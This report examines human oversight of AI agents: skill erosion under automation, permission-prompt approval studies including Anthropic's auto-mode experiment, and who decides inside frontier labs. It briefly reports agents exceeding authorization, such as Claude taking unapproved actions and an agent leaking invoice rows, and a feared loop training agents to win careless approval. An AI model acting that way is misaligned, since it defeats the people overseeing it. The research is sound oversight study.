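Most of the doctors who followed wrong AI advice in those experiments had learned medicine before AI could do much of it for them. Organizations can't count on having people with that kind of training for long. If AI does the work, experts may get out of practice and beginners may never learn the skill. There is reasonable short-term evidence that people learn less when they have AI do a task. The evidence that AI makes experts worse is much weaker, because it rests mainly on one study, and a later trial did not find the same effect.

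### An argument from 1983

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. But the operators had gained their skill by running the plant themselves. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Bainbridge argued that an expert who only monitors will slowly come to resemble the novice, and will then have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

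Calling in someone more senior doesn't necessarily help, because a supervisor who has not been practicing will have the same trouble. Bainbridge also doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since people remember best what they use often and get feedback on. She reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever intervene. (At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process back to manual at night unless managers were there.)

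The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies this argument to AI. It asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, instead of writing them, will stop noticing a strategic omission. The article cites no measurements that would answer this question.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews some measurements of pilots' skills. In one simulator study, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. In another, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach. More general research also finds that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. These findings are bad news for approvers, because their work is nearly all thinking and they may not be required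 to keep practicing the way airline pilots and reactor operators are.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors who had become used to it still did some colonoscopies without it.

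*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

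The study was observational, so it cannot separate lost skill from other changes over the same months. The biggest problem is that the mix of patients may have changed. Each percentage is the share of patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma, so it would fall if fewer patients had adenomas, even if doctors missed no more of them than before. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the centers used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come in.

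The results with AI also suggest that the patients may have changed. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Yet randomized trials have found that such systems raise the rate by about 8 points on average. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined so much that AI could not make up for the loss. Budzyń and colleagues lean toward this explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors it had already deskilled. But perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. In that case, AI may have added 2.9 points (25.3 minus 22.4), and the doctors need not have lost any skill.

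Even if the doctors got worse, they may have been looking less carefully rather than losing the ability to see adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused. They had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing. They also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, a few months of using AI seems a short time to lose skills built over decades.

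In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the researchers replied to several letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions. The search done for *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

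### Attempts to find the same effect

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closest to a replication. (Mori worked on the Polish study too.) Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

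| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the last phase, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower lies outside that interval, but it is also uncertain and could reflect a reduction as small as 11%, so the two studies do not clearly contradict each other.

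The studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. If it goes away once doctors stop using AI altogether, it sounds more like inattention than deskilling. The effect would still matter to an organization that uses AI every day and occasionally loses it, because its staff would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

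The Norwegian trial could have missed some harm to the inexperienced doctors, because they had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors has a similar problem. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving at colonoscopies without AI, and the others did not change significantly. The first group might have improved faster if their hospital had never introduced AI.

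### What beginners learn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python package for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half could consult an AI assistant that was able to write both in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

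The gap was widest on debugging (working out what is wrong with code), a skill that people who approve AI-written code need. Shen and Tamkin think people learned it by getting stuck. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one.

The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Senior engineers can therefore also fail to build new skills if AI handles each new tool for them.

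How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
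| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

Results from other experiments differ on whether AI harms learning on average, but here too, people who asked AI for explanations or hints did better later than those who asked for answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to AI raised scores on a later test without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants,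 AI improved people's work while they had it but worsened their later work without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents than from a chat assistant, since agents need less human participation. This seems likely, but they didn't test it. Their experiment lasted about an hour, whereas experienced judgment takes years to develop, and the participants had less reason to learn Trio than employees who needed it for their jobs. The experiment also didn't compare AI with a helpful colleague, who might do too much of the work too.

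Telling people to practice without AI may not be enough. In an early pilot of the experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

The Norwegian trainees probably kept more of their practice because the AI only marked possible polyps, while the trainee still steered the instrument and judged what was on the screen. Trainees can also lose practice to a machine that makes no decisions. Matt Beane, who spent two years observing how surgeons train, reported in 2019 that surgical robots had this effect. In open surgery the senior surgeon needs extra hands, so trainees gradually do more of the operation. With a robot the senior surgeon can do nearly everything alone, and the trainees Beane observed had a much smaller role. Only a minority became competent, and they did so partly by operating with less supervision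 than hospital policy required.

### Whether companies still hire beginners

A company that hires no beginners will eventually run short of experienced people, even if people can learn well from its tools. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined US payroll records and reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

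Economists dispute how much of this AI caused. Higher interest rates from 2022 and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic could also explain part of it, although the three researchers tried to remove the effect of shocks to particular firms. The Yale Budget Lab concluded later in 2025 that AI had not yet visibly disrupted the US labor market as a whole. Both findings could be right, because young people in a few exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

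Neither finding applies much to today's approvers, who began their careers before these tools existed. If junior hiring has fallen because of AI, the shortage of experienced approvers will come years later, when the people who weren't hired would have become senior.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan define verification capacity as the ability of an organization's people to detect a given kind of error without their usual automated check. They use a model to show how an organization could let this ability decline even if it foresaw the consequences.

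Suppose reviewers and an automated checker examine the same software changes. As in the earlier signal detection example, d′ measures how well they can tell bad changes from good ones. In the model, their evidence adds up in the square of d′:

d′² = 0.25 + K + G

K is the reviewers' skill, G is the checker's contribution, and 0.25 is what people without special training would notice. If the checker fails, G falls to zero. The formula gives the following detection rates when reviewers stop 5% of good changes:

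| | No special skill (K = 0) | One unit of skill (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 13% | 30% |
| Weaker checker (G = 2.25) | 47% | 59% |
| Stronger checker (G = 16) | 99.1% | 99.4% |

One unit of skill lets people catch another 11 or 12 errors in every 100 when they work with the weaker checker, but fewer than one when they work with the stronger one. Maintaining skill costs money because people have to spend time training or doing work by hand that AI would do faster. An organization with the stronger checker therefore has much less reason to pay for it, even though it would badly need the skill if the checker failed.

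Gan and Gan calculated how much skill an organization would choose to keep if it wanted to minimize the total cost of errors, practice and training. Starting after a long spell in which the checker has worked, they got these results:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
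| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker catches the most errors while the checker works, but the fewest when the checker first fails. The organization starts retraining at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

This organization bears all the harm its errors cause, so it has reason to be careful. Over the long run it misses only 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the worst checker. That trade-off may be worthwhile for ordinary mistakes, but not if a single error during an outage could be catastrophic or an attacker can wait for the outage. An organization that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, one that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that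 bears all of it.

These results come from a model, not from measurements. Gan and Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, including a loss of 15% of skill per period without new practice or training. The result depends most on the assumption that skill adds less when the checker is better. If only an expert can interpret a tool's output, a better tool could make expertise more valuable, and the organization might keep more of it. The model also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that people notice when the checker fails. The model leaves out automation bias, so real reviewers might catch fewer errors than it predicts, even when the checker works.

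### Retraining takes too long

An organization might plan to retrain its reviewers when the checker fails. Gan and Gan give a simple example of why it would still need spare skill beforehand. Suppose it needs one unit of skill to meet its standard, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. It must make four rounds of decisions with the skill it already has. If it starts with exactly 1 unit, it will have 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, and will fall short in every round but the first. To have 1 unit left in the fourth round, it must start with

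1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

The exponent is three rather than four because the first round comes before any skill has faded. In general, an organization that keeps a share q of its skill each period and waits L periods for training must start with 1/q^(L−1) times its minimum.

As a rough staffing example, a company that needs ten equally skilled reviewers, loses 10% of them each quarter and takes a year to train replacements would need about 14 at the start. It could manage with fewer if some trainees were already due to finish, or if checking by hand during the outage kept the reviewers in practice.

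### Which skills are safe to lose

People have long let some skills go when machines took over the work. Van de Sande and colleagues, who wrote one of the letters about the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to using calculators and autopilots. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps might take more care in viewing the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider the change unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people will need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

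So the test is whether anyone would need the skill at such a time. A programmer who forgets a command's exact syntax can look it up, and Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly for that reason. But Grigorev needed to know what "terraform destroy" would do to whatever was in the state file. A person who has lost that knowledge can't properly approve the command, and may not realize there is anything to look up.

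How much a loss of skill matters also depends on whether the work can wait. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, which would make the operator's ability to rescue it much less important. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight. If a failure unfolds within seconds, even a skilled person will be too slow, so only a reliable automatic response will work. Many AI agents' actions are easier to postpone than a landing. A company whose checker has failed can often leave a database change until the next day, and would then need a few experts it could call on rather than a skilled reviewer for every request.

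Gan and Gan add that an organization needs little or no reserve of human skill if it has a second check good enough to meet its standard. The organization could also refuse more proposals during an outage. In their example, the reviewers who catch 21.5% of errors while blocking 5% of good changes would catch 50.6% if they blocked 20%. These options help only if someone notices the failure. A crash is obvious, but people may need their own skill to notice that a checker is still approving changes it can no longer assess correctly.

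A skill can also be worth keeping for what people learn by using it. Writing code by hand may become unnecessary for producing software, but Shen and Tamkin's participants apparently learned to find errors by making them. A company could safely stop having people write code by hand only if something else, such as exercises with faulty code, taught them to find errors.

An organization can check whether it has lost an important skill by turning the AI off and giving its reviewers cases with known answers, including some with planted errors. It can then count both the errors they miss and their false alarms. The cases need to resemble those reviewers would face if the AI failed. If the AI is likely to fail on unfamiliar work, testing reviewers on familiar work will make them look better prepared than they are.

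## How well do people approve the actions of AI agents one by one?

In the largest test so far, reported by Anthropic in August 2026, most people approving an AI agent's actions one at a time let a dangerous one through. Testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89%. This is good reason to doubt that such approvals offer much protection, but the study doesn't show whether more experienced approvers would have done better.

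### What a permission prompt shows

A coding agent under manual approval asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

To judge a command, the user has to know what it does, what it will act on at that moment, whether the task calls for it, and whether anyone can undo it. Long practice helps most with knowing what a command does and whether it can be undone. The other two depend on the situation. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in that file. Grigorev could not have learned what was in the state file from a prompt showing only "terraform destroy".

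Some harmful approval requests contain nothing suspicious. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and later asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can see the problem only by checking how the agent built the file.

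In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, about 70% of whom had worked in IT for at least six years. Only 47.7% said they read AI agents' permission requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

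Developers who check an agent's code carefully are not much more careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than other developers (70% compared with 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. But the results suggest that neither skill at reading code nor awareness of the risks is enough to make someone a careful approver.

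### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

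The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the check to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where the check failed.

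Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's performance did not change with session length.

Anthropic connects these results with everyday use of Claude Code, where people approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The planted commands are much better evidence of how carefully people review requests than these approval rates are, because even a perfect approver would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

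However, Anthropic did not report the testers' false-alarm rate, so those in long sessions may have stopped noticing danger or become more reluctant to refuse. If testers early in a session refused 3% of harmless commands, catching 17% of the dangerous ones would mean a d′ of about 0.9. If that 3% held later in the session while they caught only 5% of dangerous commands, their d′ would be about 0.2, so they could barely tell the two apart. But if they were by then refusing only 0.5% of harmless commands, their d′ would still be about 0.9, and reluctance alone would explain the decline.

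### Inexperience, fatigue or low stakes?

Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, but it doesn't easily explain why testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts. Anthropic calls them "professional testers", but it calls them "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The post does not break down the results by experience, so we can't tell from it whether a senior engineer would have caught more.

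Even the decline may not be due to fatigue. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

The testers also had little to lose, since they were not working on their own projects, and some may have reasoned that a bad command could do no harm in a test environment. In real work, too, 82.2% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Someone who approves a risky command there might still refuse it on a company's live database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

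Anthropic published the study to justify a change to a product it sells. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or the team's administrator had chosen another setting. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan did the same, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although a configuration for health data still started with manual approval. The company had an interest in the results, but that doesn't make them wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. Willison accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions does not keep them safe. But he notes that the automated check would still have missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about its resistance to attacks.

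The check did somewhat worse on an earlier test with real mistakes. Anthropic had collected 52 cases in which Claude, working for Anthropic staff, tried to do more than they had authorized, and the check missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Grigorev did agree to the destroy command, so a check for consent might well have let it through.

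### Do people judge better when they see more?

People without a software background can do much better than Anthropic's testers when they understand what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was traveling. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

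The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. The task was also easier because more than a third of the actions were unwanted, which gave participants reason to stay alert, and because they faced 18 prompts rather than 50 or more. Some of the unwanted actions were mild, such as telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed. The two studies therefore can't show how much plain language helped, but they make it hard to blame the 13.6% entirely on a lack of technical experience.

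Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of information more directly. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 actions, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
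| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the fullest prompt, which stated the action's consequence, the volunteers refused more safe and unsafe actions alike, but they also distinguished better between the two. Their d′, a measure of that ability, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. Organizing the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the groups were small and that difference could be due to chance. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 whether or not the facts were organized this way.

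The extra information takes time to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, twice as long as with the short description. Few users would put up with that for routine commands, so better prompts are more useful if there are fewer of them.

An agent can ask for fewer approvals by submitting a whole plan before it starts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so people evidently read plans and form opinions about them. Users can read a plan's purpose in ordinary language and easily change the plan before work begins. Plans also concern the part of the work that users mostly decide themselves, as Anthropic's study of expertise showed.

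But a rejection rate doesn't measure how often people catch dangers, because a user may reject a safe plan that uses the wrong design or leaves out a feature. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were much more likely to step in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). To show that people judge safety better from plans, researchers would need to run a similar test with planted dangers. Many dangers also appear only once the agent has started. Grigorev might have learned from a plan that the agent would delete the duplicate servers, but not that it would later unpack a file describing the real ones.

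### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

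The percentages cover only flagged sessions, which weakens the comparison. If people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and 24 in each group caused serious harm, the two modes would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto-mode ones, including every harmful session, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

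Auto mode was optional at the time, so cautious users might have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Manual approval would then look worse because people used it for riskier jobs.

Some of the harm under manual approval may have come from commands that no one was prompted to approve. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written at least one rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Such harm would still be a failure of manual approval as people use it, but it would be weak evidence of how well they judge the prompts they see.

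### What experienced users do instead

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Meanwhile, users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns when they had completed about 10 sessions, and in around 9% when they were more experienced. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

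Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, watching the agent and intervening at the right moment may provide better oversight than repeatedly clicking "approve". Anthropic therefore argues that governments should not require a person to approve every action.

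The figures could also mean that people check less as they get used to the agent and that their interruptions do not make up for it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as giving the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons that Anthropic lists. An interruption may also come too late, since a command can delete a database before the user understands what is happening.

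Other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that new users approve each action partly because the product was set up that way. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Anthropic measured experience with Claude Code, not with the work itself, so these findings don't show how seasoned judgment affects oversight. A beginner at programming with 750 sessions would count as more experienced than an engineer with twenty years of practice who is new to the tool. Even if experienced users oversee coding agents well by watching them, this method may not suit other fields. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and compare, and that monitoring may work differently where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

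### Are agents pushing people out of the decision?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the job of approving actions makes people worse at it. An approver has to judge each step as an expert would while remembering what the agent has already done and anticipating what could go wrong. Agents produce actions and explanations faster than anyone can follow, so approvers get tired and fall back on shortcuts. Like Bainbridge, Mitchell and colleagues also expect people to lose skills they no longer practice.

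They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could reward agents for presenting their work that way, which would make careless approval even more likely.

This position paper draws on other people's research, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The decline in attention fits Anthropic's experiment well. The loss of skill is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it among experts, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the feedback loop could happen, but they have not observed it.

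If people approve nearly every command but question two plans in five, a model could check the commands while they concentrate on what the agent should be doing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for matters that require no judgment, and they want organizations to save experts' attention for decisions that need it. But they doubt that better tools will be enough, because people still need the skill and alertness to use them. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. People could therefore judge a plan well and still be wrong about what the agent will do.

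It is also unclear whether people use the freed attention in this way. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Those users may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode caused the increase, they spent some of the time it saved producing more code for someone to review.

Fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions either. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and left people to judge the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. They blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people who had judged all 18 actions. Eighteen actions may be too few for fatigue to matter, so filtering could still help in a long session. The maker of the coding tool Cursor reports that with its automated review, only about 7% of chats interrupt the user.

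Auto mode also moves authority over each command from the user to the AI model that checks it and the people who write the model's rules. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block, and customers can change them. A novice who uses auto mode may therefore get better protection than an expert who approves prompts without careful review, provided that whoever set the rules understood the risks. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves. An expert with the time and information to do that properly could be very valuable, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

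## Who makes the important decisions inside frontier AI labs, and on what knowledge?

Frontier labs, which develop the most capable general AI models, also use AI agents heavily, and their staff have to approve much more than single commands. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. Senior people there still decide whether to release a model, but AI systems now make many of the smaller technical decisions. Other AI systems select the few of these that a person will look at afterwards. There is little evidence that junior staff have taken over decisions from senior ones.

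### Who signs what

Four kinds of approval matter most. An engineer accepts code that an agent has written, and a researcher chooses the next experiment. Somebody lets staff use a new model, and somebody later lets the public use it. Engineers can usually reverse a bad code change, and a poor experiment mostly wastes time and computing power. Letting staff use a faulty model is riskier, because they may have it write code for its successor before anyone discovers the fault.

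The labs' safety policies mainly cover the models and leave code and experiments to ordinary management. In 2025 the policies divided responsibility for release roughly like this:

| Company | Who decided | Who advised or could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal and outside experts gave feedback; the company told its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some directors |
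| OpenAI | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose | A Safety Advisory Group of staff made recommendations; the board could reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | A governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | Staff submitted a "safety case", a written argument that the risks were acceptable |

These arrangements may have changed. Anthropic's latest policy took effect in July 2026, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

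None of the 2025 policies set a minimum level of experience for the people who make release decisions. In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer. He is a co-founder and physicist who had helped work out how models improve as they get larger. He has deep experience of training models, but a release decision can also depend on whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Kahneman and Klein found that expertise is usually patchy, so even a very experienced officer has to rely on other people's judgment for part of the decision.

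The rules for internal use have been less clear. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety-case reviews to large-scale use inside the company. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered an unreleased model called "Model 2". This model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for an earlier model, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Public accounts do not make clear who decides when staff may start using such a model, or how much experience that person has.

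### More code than anyone can read

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, since a program can be much longer than it needs to be, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to check the code.

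Suppose an engineer in 2024 needed one hour to check a day's code. At the same speed, 45 times as much code would take 45 hours, so an engineer who spent eight hours only checking code would get through about 18% of it. Judging by volume alone, engineers now seem to accept a lot of code that no person has read closely, though some of it may be much quicker to check than what engineers wrote by hand.

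Because Claude could write nearly all the code while people still decided what to build, Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports a share of about 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

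To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so the estimate of Claude's role comes from Claude itself. If people settle an important question in conversation and leave no record, the estimate will probably understate their role. The figure also doesn't measure how important the tasks were, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still make few of the decisions that determine what the next model will be like.

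The other labs have published less, and much of it is old. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. OpenAI said a year later that its coding agent, Codex, automatically reviewed almost every proposed code change at the company. Neither statement covers how carefully people look at the code or how senior those people are. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, public evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

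### Who sees what the agents do

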